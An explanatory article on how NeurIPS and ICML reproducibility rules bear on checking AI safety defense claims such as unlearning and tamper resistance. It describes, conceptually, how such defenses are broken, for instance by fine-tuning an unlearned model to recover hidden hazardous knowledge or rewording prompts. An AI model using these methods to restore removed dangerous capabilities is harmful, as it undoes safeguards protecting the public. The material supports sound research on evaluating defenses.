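# Conference reproducibility rules and the evidence for AI safety defenses

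## What a defense claim says and what is needed to check it

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, two of the largest being NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). In some accepted papers, researchers report that they have made a model safer, either by making it withstand attempts to misuse it or by removing knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. These are *defense claims*, claims that a model or method withstands a stated class of attacks up to a stated budget. Neither conference requires researchers to release the model, and some defense claims cannot be checked without it.

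A language model is a computer program whose behavior depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta that researchers often use for experiments of this kind, has about eight billion of them. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the model predicts its training text well. It starts with pretraining, a long stage on a vast quantity of general text, followed by fine-tuning in shorter rounds on selected text. A *checkpoint* is a file of the weights saved at one moment in a training run. Anyone who has the file can run the model, inspect its inner workings and train it further.

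### Robustness, unlearning and tamper resistance

A robust model keeps behaving correctly when an attacker chooses its inputs. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers. An attacker slightly alters the pixels of a photograph, and the classifier mislabels it although it looks the same to a person. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. The counterpart for chatbots is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to give help it would normally refuse.

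Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, specified knowledge. The gap between "has" and "shows" is large. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the stricter promise an exact meaning. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the weights after ordinary training, and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the fact if

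I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I stands for mutual information. In words, someone who studied the unlearned weights with unlimited skill would find out nothing about which year is right. Had the organization started in 1949, the weights would differ only by the ordinary randomness of training. A model that merely hides the fact may give the same wrong answers in a test, but its weights still depend on the year, and an attacker may find a way to get it out.

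A safeguard is tamper-resistant if it survives an attacker who can change the model's weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume the attacker has the checkpoint and limited computing power, for example enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. The limit is necessary because an attacker with the resources to pretrain a model could make one without the safeguard. The defender also has to keep the model useful, since overwriting the weights with random noise would resist tampering but leave a model that no one could use.

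### The form of the claim

All three promises fit one sentence about a model M:

For every attack in class A with a budget of at most B, the harmful score of M is at most x.

The harmful score might be the share of dangerous requests that the model fulfils, or the share of questions it answers correctly on a test of dangerous knowledge. Class A specifies what the attacker may do (reword prompts, alter pixels, fine-tune), and B limits how much the attacker may do. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives a complete example from image classification, in which the model is 90% accurate against an attacker who has full access to it and can change each pixel by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. In this example, x is an error rate of 10%.

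In security research, a threat model is a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that a defense without one is usually either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The threat model also limits which attacks can refute the claim. If the claim is that a model resists 500 steps of fine-tuning, breaking it with 5,000 steps reveals something useful about the model but does not refute the claim.

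One successful attack within the budget refutes the claim. Failed attacks cannot prove it, because it covers every attack in the class, including those nobody has thought of. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason and show how little random testing helps: if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but an attacker does not pick cases at random. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that in computer security generally, observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure. Mathematical proof partly solves this problem. For some networks designed for the purpose, researchers can prove that no small change to an input will cause an error, but the proof generally holds only for a specific list of inputs.

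Repeating the authors' own tests cannot establish a defense claim. If a second team reruns the same twenty attacks and they all fail again, this confirms that the authors reported honestly, but not that a different attack would fail. The original attacks may also have failed for mundane reasons, such as a badly chosen setting. Stronger evidence comes from an *adaptive attack*, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defense, and stronger still from a *re-test*, in which people other than the authors do the attacking. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tested thirteen defenses with adaptive attacks. The researchers read each defense's paper for reasons it might fail, studied the source code and then built attacks to fit. The code for all thirteen was available, either publicly or on request.

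### What a checker can do with the paper, the code, queries or the checkpoint

A checker who has only the paper can see whether the claim is complete and whether the authors' attacks belong to the class they name. To go further, the checker has to rebuild the defense from its description, which is slow and often fails. Carlini and colleagues report that one team, re-testing defenses from a 2018 conference, spent five times as long re-implementing them as attacking them. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, cite one researcher who tried to rebuild 255 machine learning papers without the authors' code and succeeded with 63.5% of them. When a rebuilt defense breaks, its authors can always answer that the checker built it wrong.

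Access to the code removes most of that excuse. The checker can test claims about the *method* by reading what the authors did, looking for mistakes in their evaluation, and training a new model the same way.

With query access, the model stays on its developer's servers, and the checker sends prompts and reads the answers. This provides evidence about the actual system, which is why *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, treats query access as the minimum an auditor needs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out which tests each form of access allows. Queries are enough to run fixed test sets, hand-written attacks and attacks developed on another model. A checker needs more access to use the weights to compute the most damaging change to an input, to alter the model's internal activations,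 or to fine-tune the model. Queries alone can therefore refute a claim that a model is robust to prompts, but they cannot test a claim that it resists tampering.

Another drawback of hosted models is that the developer can replace them. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of pitfalls in security research on language models, counts it as an error to write "GPT-4" instead of the dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. It also counts it as an error not to specify whether queries went through the API or the web page, since the two may have different filters and hidden instructions.

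With the checkpoint, a checker can do everything that query access allows, and can also fine-tune the exact model in the paper and attack its internals. Under an intermediate arrangement, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, the checker can run any procedure on the model, including fine-tuning, but cannot copy the weights. For testing a defense claim, this is nearly as good as having the checkpoint, if the host actually allows any procedure.

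Hicsonmez and colleagues observe that a checkpoint's weights alone reveal little about how the model was trained or on what data. If authors claim that their training recipe will also protect other models, a checker needs the code.

### Why the code does not give back the same model

Retraining a model from its training code takes some computing time, and in practice the new model differs from the original. Training uses random numbers, for example to order the data, and a different seed leads to different weights. The release may also omit hyperparameters, the settings that the experimenter picks by hand. Part of the data may be missing too, which is likely when the data are dangerous.

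Checking a defense also requires knowing how its training checkpoint was chosen. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. For each method, they saved eight checkpoints, evenly spaced over the training run, and reported the one with the best balance between forgetting and general ability. They disclosed this selection and released 64 models. A checker who had only the code and no description of the selection could easily stop training at a different point and get a noticeably weaker or stronger defense. Hicsonmez and colleagues list undisclosed selection of the best checkpoint from several training attempts as a possible explanation for results that nobody manages to reproduce.

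For an ordinary benchmark result, the difference between the original model and a retrained one may not matter much, since readers accept moderate variation between runs. But a defense claim concerns the worst case, and two models with the same average score can behave differently under attack. If a checker breaks a retrained model, that is evidence against the claim that the method works reliably, but it doesn't refute the claim about the model in the paper. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask authors to release the model they evaluated, and warn that a different one is much less useful.

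### An invented example

Suppose a team takes an open model that scores 70% on 1,000 four-option questions about dangerous biology. After unlearning, it scores 26%. Guessing gives 25%, and the margin of error with 1,000 questions is about 2.7 points, so the model's score is indistinguishable from guessing. The team claims that the knowledge is gone from the weights, and that no fine-tuning of up to 500 steps will raise the score above 35% on questions outside the fine-tuning data.

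A checker can use the paper to confirm the arithmetic and notice that the authors tried fine-tuning at only one learning rate (the size of each training step). Testing only one rate is a reason to doubt the defense, but it doesn't show that the defense fails.

A checker who has the code trains a new model, which scores 28% before fine-tuning and 58% after. The authors reply that they stopped training earlier and used some data they had to withhold. They may be right, but the checker has no way to verify this.

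A checker with query access asks the 1,000 questions again, and the model scores 26%. It scores 29% when the questions are reworded and 28% when it is first shown five solved examples. Queries like these sometimes succeed. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that rewording or five examples could raise accuracy more than tenfold for the methods it tested, which means the starting score was below 10%, far under chance on a four-option test. But when such queries fail, that is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. In the comparison by Che and colleagues, one method left Llama 3 8B at 26% on a real test of this kind. The best of five prompt attacks raised that to 28%, and the best attack on the weights or activations raised it to 66%, compared with 70% for the original model.

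The checker with the checkpoint can use Deeb and Roger's procedure. The checker splits the questions into 800 for training and 200 for testing, chosen so that knowing the answers to the 800 does not help with the 200. The checker then fine-tunes the unlearned model on the 800 for 300 steps and asks it the 200. If the knowledge was only hidden, training on some of the facts tends to bring back the others.

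| Model | Treatment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | None, all 1,000 questions | 26% |
| Unlearned | Fine-tuned on 800, tested on 200 | 62% |
| Original | Fine-tuned on 800, tested on 200 | 70% |
| Control that never met the facts | Fine-tuned on 800, tested on 200 | 31% |

The 62% result refutes the claim about fine-tuning, wherever the knowledge came from, because it was reached within the budget and exceeds 35% by far more than the margin of about 7 points for 200 questions. Testing the claim that the knowledge is gone also requires the control, because the fine-tuning might have taught the model something new. The same training lifts a model that never had the facts to only 31%, so most of the knowledge behind the 62% must have been in the weights already. Deeb and Roger ran such a control with random names and birthdays, and a model that had never trained on them reached at most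 31.2%.

They measure the outcome by a recovery rate, the unlearned model's score after retraining divided by the original model's score after the same retraining. Here that is 62/70, or 89%. In their own experiments on knowledge from pretraining, every method they tested had a recovery rate of at least 88%. The ratio somewhat overstates the attacker's success because it doesn't account for guessing. A model with none of the knowledge left would score 25% and show a "recovery" of 36%, so the gap to the control is a better guide.

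If the checker had scored 32% instead of 62%, the result would have been consistent with both claims but would have proved neither. Deeb and Roger note that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, in which case training on some facts would not necessarily uncover the rest.

### Reproducing a result and re-testing a defense

Conference rules mostly speak of *reproducibility*, and the word has a fixed meaning. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, awards badges to papers whose artifacts have passed a check, an artifact being anything besides the paper that supports its results: code, data, checkpoints, logs. Under the definitions in ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is reproduced when an independent group obtains it with the authors' own artifacts, and replicated when the group obtains it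 with artifacts that it developed independently. (Until 2020 ACM used the two words the other way round, which still confuses readers of older papers.)

In the example above, a checker who loads the checkpoint, asks the 1,000 questions and gets 26% has reproduced a correct result, even though the defense claim is false. For a typical machine learning paper reporting that a new method scores a few points higher on a benchmark, reproduction covers most of what a reader wants to know. For a defense, it covers only the attacks the authors happened to try. Even for ordinary results, the first version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* called rerunning the authors' artifacts "a weak form of reproducibility".

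### How a conference reviews a paper

Authors submit a paper by a deadline, usually anonymously, and may attach a supplement with proofs, code or logs. The program chairs, who run the review process and make the final decisions, have each paper sent to several reviewers, who are researchers in the field and mostly unpaid. An area chair oversees the reviews for a set of papers. The reviewers write their assessments, the authors respond in a rebuttal, the reviewers discuss the paper, and the area chair recommends accepting or rejecting it. If a reviewer or area chair flags a paper for possible harm, it also goes to an ethics review, which is advisory. If the paper is accepted, the authors prepare a final version. A link to the code often first appears in this version, after the reviewers have finished.

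Reviewers have a few weeks for several papers, so they only have time for quick checks. Hicsonmez and colleagues asked five experienced reviewers to verify reported scores by rerunning the authors' evaluation script on saved outputs. This took about 5 minutes for a short script and between 45 minutes and an hour for a longer one. But Deeb and Roger's retraining test needs a graphics processor and a search over settings. They tried six learning rates on two splits of the data, which meant twelve fine-tuning runs for each unlearned model. Hardly any reviewer will do that before a deadline, so other groups have to do the re-tests after publication, with whatever the authors chose to release.

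## What NeurIPS and ICML require in 2026

Authors mostly decide how much those groups have to work with. NeurIPS and ICML both expect authors to make their experiments reproducible, but a written description can be enough. Neither conference has a separate rule for defense claims, so authors fill out the same forms for a paper about a tamper-resistant model as for one about a faster training method. This describes the main track of each conference, where most papers appear. NeurIPS also has an Evaluations and Datasets track with stricter rules on artifacts.

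### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS started a reproducibility program in 2019, with a code submission policy and a checklist. In 2020 it added broader impact statements and an ethics review. In 2021 the program chairs combined the questions into a single Paper Checklist. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues explain in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that they wanted to burden authors as little as possible. They made most questions about disclosure, such as whether the authors described the limitations of their work or included their code. They expected some authors to answer "no" and did not want reviewers to reject papers for it.

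The 2026 NeurIPS checklist has sixteen items. Authors answer each one with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and add one or two sentences of justification. In the paper template, NeurIPS tells authors that it will reject papers that lack the checklist without reviewing them, and that it will publish the answers with the final version. It adds that a "no" is generally not grounds for rejection if they justify it properly.

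Item 4, on reproducibility, comes closest to a requirement. Authors state whether the paper contains all the information others need to reproduce its main experimental results, with or without the code. NeurIPS warns that reviewers will not take a "no" well, a warning it gives for only one other item, item 1, on whether the abstract and introduction accurately reflect what the paper achieves. Every submission must offer "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility". Depending on the paper, this can be detailed instructions, access to a hosted model, a released checkpoint or something else that suits the research. If the contribution is a new model, others should be able to use it or rebuild it, for example from an open dataset or from instructions for constructing one. Authors may restrict a closed model to registered users, as long as other researchers have some way to reproduce or verify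 the results.

These options differ greatly in how well they let others check a defense claim. A checker who rebuilds a model from instructions gets a different model, and a checker who can only send prompts cannot test a claim about fine-tuning. Yet a team that claims its model resists 500 steps of fine-tuning can satisfy item 4 by hosting the model on a server where nobody can fine-tune it. Item 4 also concerns only the results in the paper, so authors satisfy it if others can repeat their attacks and get the same numbers. "Verifying" could be read to include testing with new attacks, but NeurIPS does not define the word.

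Item 5 of the NeurIPS checklist covers open access to code and data. NeurIPS encourages release but accepts "no" as an answer. Reviewers may not reject a paper simply for not including code, "unless this is central to the contribution", as with a new open-source benchmark. The online checklist guidelines include the sample answer "no because the code is proprietary".

A reviewer would have weak grounds for rejecting a paper about a safer model because the model was not released. The reviewer could argue that the model is as central to that paper as a benchmark is to a benchmark paper, since later researchers need the thing itself in both cases. But the exception mentions code, not checkpoints, and the researchers could reply that their contribution is the method and that the model only demonstrates it.

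In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) asks authors whose code is not self-contained and executable to explain why. It suggests two possible reasons, that the experiments need special hardware or that the code depends on software that is not free. Danger is not on the list, but authors who withhold a model because they consider it dangerous don't need a listed reason, because nothing requires them to release it. Without that requirement, nobody is responsible for checking whether the danger is real.

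Several other items would help a reader judge a defense, if the authors answer them fully. Item 2 covers their assumptions and how the results might change if these fail. Item 6 covers the training details, including how they chose the hyperparameters. Item 8 covers whether the project took more computing than the reported experiments, for example because of failed attempts, so a reader could learn that the authors trained many models and reported one. No item covers which saved checkpoint the authors picked and why, although that choice can noticeably change how strong a defense looks.

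Item 11 covers the release of models that have a high risk of misuse. Authors describe their safeguards, such as usage guidelines that users have to accept, access restrictions, or safety filters. NeurIPS acknowledges that effective safeguards are difficult and asks for a best effort in good faith. Authors who release no model can say so in a sentence, so item 11 is easiest to answer for a potentially dangerous model when the authors don't release it.

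### Scrutiny and control in the Code of Ethics

In item 9, authors confirm that their research conforms to the NeurIPS Code of Ethics. Under the Code's clause on access to artifacts, researchers who release something should also make accessible what others need to understand it, such as the code, hyperparameters and weights, "to enable external scrutiny and auditing". The clause on responsible release covers models that are dual-use (useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes) or otherwise have a high risk of misuse. Researchers should release these with safeguards that allow controlled use, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct first.

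An author can follow both clauses at once for most models, but the clauses conflict for an unlearned model. Suppose a team says it has removed a model's knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous. Scrutinizing that claim means trying to restore the knowledge, most informatively by fine-tuning, while controlling the model means preventing people from restoring it. A code of conduct that forbids users to restore the knowledge also forbids the re-test. Safety filters don't resolve the conflict, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. If the team instead keeps the model on its own server behind a filter, a checker can't tell whether the model or the filter is refusing.

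Gated access could satisfy both clauses under the right conditions. The team could give the checkpoint to registered researchers, let them attack it however they like, and forbid them to share a model whose knowledge they have restored. NeurIPS allows this kind of arrangement, and item 10 mentions gated release as a way to reduce harm. But NeurIPS leaves the details to the authors, including who qualifies, how quickly they must answer a request, and whether they may refuse someone who wants to prove them wrong.

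Neither clause requires authors to release a model. NeurIPS introduces this part of the Code as a set of proposals, and both clauses apply only once authors have decided to release something. Another clause, on reproducibility, covers every submission. Authors must give readers enough information to reproduce the results, which they can do in several ways, including by providing model weights or describing the code.

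NeurIPS can investigate possible violations of the Code at any time, even after the conference, and can revoke a paper's publication status, which is a heavier penalty than the Code's wording suggests. It could in principle penalize authors who promise a checkpoint in their checklist and never post it, since the published checklist would be evidence of the promise. NeurIPS would decide whether a broken promise counts as a violation.

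### How reviewers use the answers

Reviewers get the checklist with the paper and may use it in their review. The handbook says that a "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection, and that reviewers should reward authors for being open about limitations. This protects honest authors, but it also makes "no, the model is dangerous" an acceptable answer that reviewers have little reason to question.

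Reviewers rate quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, but the review form has no score for reproducibility. NeurIPS mentions reproduction under clarity in its reviewing guidelines, where it says that a superbly written paper gives an expert enough information to reproduce the results. The quality score covers whether the claims are well supported, so a reviewer would object under quality if a defense had been tested against too few attacks.

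Reproducibility comes up again in the overall score, which runs from 1 to 6. Among other qualities, a 6 goes to papers with exceptionally strong reproducibility and a 5 to papers with good to excellent reproducibility. The form lists "inadequate reproducibility" as an example of a fault that fits a score of 2, which means reject. The descriptions of the two borderline scores, 3 and 4, do not mention it. Two reviewers could therefore apply the form correctly and still give the same defense paper different scores, a 2 because nobody can check the model or a 5 because the appendix describes the training in detail.

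Authors also choose one of five contribution types, and reviewers interpret the criteria differently for each. A "Concept & Feasibility" paper may present an idea too large to validate in one paper, but its claims still need strong support. A "Negative Results" paper must be surprising and offer deeper analysis than the observation that something did not work. Another group re-testing a defense might choose this type, but by then a reviewer who has seen many defenses fail may not be surprised by one more failure. None of the types has criteria for released weights.

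Reviewers do not have to check the artifacts or read the supplement. In its template, NeurIPS tells authors to treat the appendix as "optional reading" and to put critical experiments in the main text, which is limited to nine pages. The evidence for a defense is largely a list of attacks that failed, and a long list with all its settings may not fit.

Reviewers who run submitted code take on some risk and a good deal of work. NeurIPS does not vet the code for security, so it recommends running it in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine or a cloud computer cut off from the network. Reviewers may not pass the code to any language model that NeurIPS has not approved, so they cannot give the job to an outside coding agent. Until the material becomes public, they may use it only for the review. A reviewer who broke a defense could report the result in the review but could not pass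 the code to a colleague for a second test.

The size of the conference makes thorough checks even less likely. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. NeurIPS would need more than twice as many reviewer hours to give each paper as much attention as in 2020.

### Ethics review

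Ethics reviewers comment on the risks of a flagged paper and suggest ways to reduce them, and the authors can respond. The ethics reviewers cannot reject the paper, but the program chairs can in extreme cases, regardless of its scientific quality. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the main committee as the "sole decision-making process" and mentions rejection only for submissions that have grossly violated the Code of Ethics. It asks each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers, mostly within a two-week period in July.

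The ethics review chairs published counts for the early years of the process, covering 2021 in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) and 2022 and 2023 in NeurIPS (2023).

| Year | Main-track submissions | Flagged for ethics review | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 362 | 3.5% |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 395 | 3.2% |

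The 2022 figure is uncertain. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports 419 flagged papers in the main track, 103 of which had no apparent ethical issue. Reviewers had flagged more than 112 papers without giving a reason. If the 2023 rate still applied in 2025, about 690 papers would have gone to ethics review.

Few flags change whether a paper is accepted. In 2021 the chairs accepted eight papers on condition of specific changes, and all eight eventually got in. They rejected one paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time.

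Whether a paper gets an ethics review depends heavily on who reads it. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees as an experiment. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. That is more than the overlap of about 0.6 papers expected from random flagging (23 × 22 / 882), but each committee still missed most of the papers the other flagged. Bengio and colleagues report that 97% of the flags came from a single reviewer.

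An ethics review could reduce how much of a defense paper's code or data is released. In 2021, some ethics reviewers recommended restricting the distribution of data or code, while others asked for better documentation of the model or dataset. Bengio and colleagues list the most common problems, among them fake content, surveillance, withdrawn datasets and attacks on public systems that researchers had not reported to the owners. The list does not include safety claims that outsiders could not check.

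The 2026 review form shows the same priorities. Reviewers can flag a concern about safety and security, but NeurIPS tells them to report clear problems directly to the area chair, who may ask for a revision or reject the paper. One of its two examples of a clear problem is a paper that fails to discuss dual-use implications. NeurIPS has no matching provision for a safety claim about a model that nobody else can test.

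### Sending a checkpoint to the reviewers

Suppose the authors are willing to let reviewers test the model. At NeurIPS they can attach one ZIP file of up to 100 MB, and an ordinary language model is much too big for that. With 8 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, it takes up

8,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 16 GB,

or 160 times the limit. Storing each parameter in half a byte, a common way to shrink models, would bring this down to 4 GB, which is still 40 times too much. It would also change the weights slightly, so reviewers would no longer be testing quite the same model. At 2 bytes per parameter, the largest model that fits has 50 million parameters, enough for many image classifiers.

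The one way to get a defended language model into the file is as a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the original model unchanged. For a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, an adapter of rank r consists of two thin matrices with r(m + n) numbers in total, compared with mn in the full matrix. To get the changed model, one multiplies the thin matrices and adds the result to the original weights.

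Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and each layer has a query projection of 4,096 by 4,096 and a value projection of 1,024 by 4,096. (These are two of the matrices with which the model works out which earlier words matter for the next one.) An adapter of rank 8 on both takes

- 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers for each query projection,
- 8 × (1,024 + 4,096) = 40,960 numbers for each value projection,
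- 32 × (65,536 + 40,960) = 3,407,872 numbers in all, or about 7 MB at 2 bytes each.

Even a rank-64 adapter file would be only about 55 MB. A reviewer could merge it into the public Llama 3 8B to get the authors' exact model. This works only if the authors trained their defense as an adapter. If the training changed all the weights freely, a file of the changes is generally as big as the model.

Authors can also link to a larger file. The NeurIPS code policy lets them provide large datasets through an anonymous web address, and the handbook permits links to outside material if reviewers can open them anonymously. Neither document mentions checkpoints or rules them out, so the 100 MB limit is only an inconvenience for authors who plan ahead. But reviewers then have to download 16 GB from an unknown address, after NeurIPS has warned them that links may contain security vulnerabilities or record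 their IP addresses.

Sharing becomes harder after the first reviews. Authors can answer each review in up to 10,000 characters, but they cannot upload files, revise the supplement or include links. The only exception is that they may send the area chair an anonymized link to code if a reviewer has asked for it. A reviewer who discovers at this stage that only the model weights would settle a question has no clear way to get them. An area chair might let authors put a checkpoint in the code repository, but authors cannot count on this.

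Authors may report new results in their response to reviewers. If a reviewer asks whether the defense survives a higher learning rate, the authors can run the experiment and report the result, which the reviewer has to trust. This means the people who designed the defense also run the extra attack on it.

### ICML's code policies from 2019 to 2026

ICML has moved in the same direction but with fewer forms. In 2019 its program chairs made code submission optional and said they expected to accept good papers without it. They treated code as further evidence that the results were credible and gave papers with code more visibility. They did not ask for private data, and suggested that authors submit a toy dataset to show how the code worked.

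For 2024, ICML adapted the 2022 NeurIPS checklist into guidelines for reviewers to consider. It accepted "no because the code is proprietary" as an answer and asked authors who could not release a new asset, such as a dataset or model, to state why.

In its 2026 author instructions, ICML encourages authors to submit code and says that reproducibility and easy availability of code will count in the decision, but it does not say how much. This seems stricter than the 2019 policy, under which authors who did not submit code missed out on a bonus but had no reason to expect a penalty. None of these policies requires authors to provide a checkpoint.

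ICML's 2026 call for papers requires authors to support all claims with "reproducible experiments and/or sound theoretical analysis", which sounds stricter than anything in the NeurIPS rules. Under ACM's definition of reproduction, an experiment without available artifacts could not qualify. ICML cannot be using that definition, since it lets authors choose whether to submit code. It offers no definition of its own, so reviewers have to decide what "reproducible" means for a model they cannot obtain.

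ICML's reviewer instructions use nearly the same overall scale as NeurIPS and mention reproducibility in the descriptions of scores 6, 5 and 2. Reviewers have four weeks and can choose whether to look at the appendices or the supplement. ICML's practical rules differ more from those of NeurIPS than its scale does.

| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility form | Required checklist | None in the author instructions |
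| Supplement | One ZIP file of up to 100 MB | ZIP or PDF; code may be in an anonymous repository |
| Authors' response | 10,000 characters per review; no links, except to code that reviewers asked for | 5,000 characters per round; anonymous links allowed, but reviewers need not follow them |
| Fate of the submitted supplement | Reviewers keep code and data confidential | Public if the paper is accepted |

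Starting in 2026, ICML publishes the original submission of every accepted paper, including the supplement, on OpenReview, the website that both conferences use for reviewing. This matters most for hazardous material. If a team includes its dangerous test questions so that reviewers can see how hard they are, the questions become public if the paper is accepted. Putting them in an anonymous repository would keep them out of the published file, but the file would still contain a link that anyone could follow, and ICML requires authors to leave submitted code unchanged after the deadline. ICML does not describe any way to show material only to reviewers.

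To address possible harm, ICML requires an impact statement at the end of the paper. Authors whose work has only the usual consequences of machine learning research may use a standard sentence to say that there is nothing specific to highlight. According to ICML's *Research Ethics* page, authors should also make a reasonable effort to identify the risks of their methods and data and explain their decisions. ICML strongly encourages them to propose ways of reducing the risks. The page contains no guidance on when to release or withhold a model. For a fuller discussion, it refers readers to the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, which contains the two clauses on scrutiny and control. As at NeurIPS, ethics reviewers can only advise, and program chairs can reject a paper in extreme cases.

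### An unlearning paper without its weights

The invented team from the earlier example now submits its paper. Its unlearned model scores 26% on the biology questions. The team tried one learning rate and claims that no fine-tuning of up to 500 steps will raise the score above 35%. It will share the training code but withholds the checkpoint, the questions and the biology texts it used for unlearning, because it considers them dangerous.

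At NeurIPS, the team might fill in the relevant parts of the checklist like this:

| Item | Answer | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Reproducibility | Yes | The appendix lists all settings and describes the training texts. |
| 5. Code and data | No | The code is in the supplement. The texts and questions are hazardous. |
| 6. Experimental details | Yes | The paper gives the learning rate and the number of steps. |
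| 11. Safeguards | N/A | The team releases no model. |

The "no" under item 5 is acceptable, but the "yes" under item 4 is open to challenge. The team has produced a new model, so others should be able to use it or rebuild it, and rebuilding it requires the texts or instructions for collecting them. Good instructions for collecting dangerous biology texts would also be hazardous, so the team has kept its description vague. A careful reviewer could say that the paper gives others no way to use the model or rebuild it.

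NeurIPS recognizes that reproducibility can be tricky and lets authors describe their own arrangement for it, so the team offers to let registered researchers send prompts to the model. Those researchers can confirm the 26% figure but cannot test the claim about fine-tuning, which is what makes the paper interesting.

One reviewer gives the paper a 2 for inadequate reproducibility and asks for the weights. Another gives it a 5 for an important problem and a clear description of the method. In its response, the team declines to share the weights and reports runs at five more learning rates, where the highest score is 33%. The area chair has to choose between the two reviewers with no rule on whether a defense claim needs a checkpoint. If someone flags the paper for ethics review, the ethics reviewers will see that the team withheld the dangerous parts and are more likely to approve of this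 than to object.

ICML has no checklist. The team writes an impact statement about biological misuse and puts its code in the supplement with a harmless toy dataset, because the supplement will become public if the paper is accepted. Reviewers can credit the team for the code. A reviewer may object that the experiments are not "reproducible" without the model, but the team can point out that ICML does not require them to provide it.

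A reviewer at either conference can raise the most effective objection from the paper alone. The team claims that *no* fine-tuning within the budget will succeed, based on a handful of runs. Under item 1 at NeurIPS, claims should match the experimental results and reflect how far they are likely to generalize, and ICML asks reviewers whether the claims are well supported. A reviewer can therefore insist that the team claim only that the attacks it tried failed. The team can make that change in an afternoon, and either conference could then accept the paper without anyone outside the team having fine-tuned the model.

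## How authors and reviewers of defense papers use the rules

A checklist that accepts "no" as an answer can still change behavior, because some authors would rather release their code than answer "no" publicly. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, looked for such an effect across the field. They collected 56,800 papers published from 2014 to 2024 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and two broader AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. They analyzed only the roughly 92% that reported experiments.

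Coakley and colleagues used a language model to check the text of each paper for seven items: a link to the code, an open dataset, the division of the data into training and test sets, pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm), the hardware, the software with version numbers, and the experimental settings. They tuned their prompts on 400 papers that people had already annotated, and later checked 160 randomly chosen results by hand. Model weights were not among the seven items, so the study doesn't show how many papers came with a checkpoint. A paper counts as having open code if it contains a link to the code, even if the link is broken.

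### Open code before and after the checklists

The share of papers with a code link rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, and the share with both code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. From these figures Coakley and colleagues estimate that 64% of the 2024 papers could be reproduced, up from 28% in 2014. They did not rerun any experiments. They took success rates from an earlier study, 86% for papers with code and open data and 33% for papers with open data only, and weighted them by the share of papers in each group:

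0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%.

The 86% comes from six successes in seven papers. With so few papers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 49% to 97%.

To see whether checklists had contributed, Coakley and colleagues fitted a straight line to each conference's yearly figures before the checklist and another to the figures after it. For open code, the lines rise at these rates, in percentage points a year:

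| Conference | Checklist since | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2019 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| AAAI | 2021 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| IJCAI | 2021 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| ICLR | 2022 (optional statement) | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| ICML | 2023 | 5.7 | 1.4 |

Growth sped up slightly, and only at IJCAI. The ICML figure means little because the trend line after the checklist covers only two years. For all five conferences together, growth rose from 4.2 to 5.8 points a year, but that comparison splits the data at 2019, when only NeurIPS had a checklist.

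The test compared growth before and after the checklist for seven questions at five conferences, or 35 comparisons. Growth was faster after the checklist in 15 of them, and chance alone would give 17 or 18, so the test found no sign that checklists sped up growth. The test ignores the size of each change, which matters for one question. At NeurIPS, the share of papers that describe their hardware grew by 0.8 points a year until 2019 and by 11.7 afterward.

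Growth at NeurIPS was faster after 2019 for five of the seven questions. The exceptions were open code and open datasets, the only two that require authors to share something or to use data that others have shared. This pattern is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce five or more out of seven about 23% of the time. Still, it would be expected from a form that mostly requests disclosure, since authors can name their graphics processor in one sentence without sharing anything.

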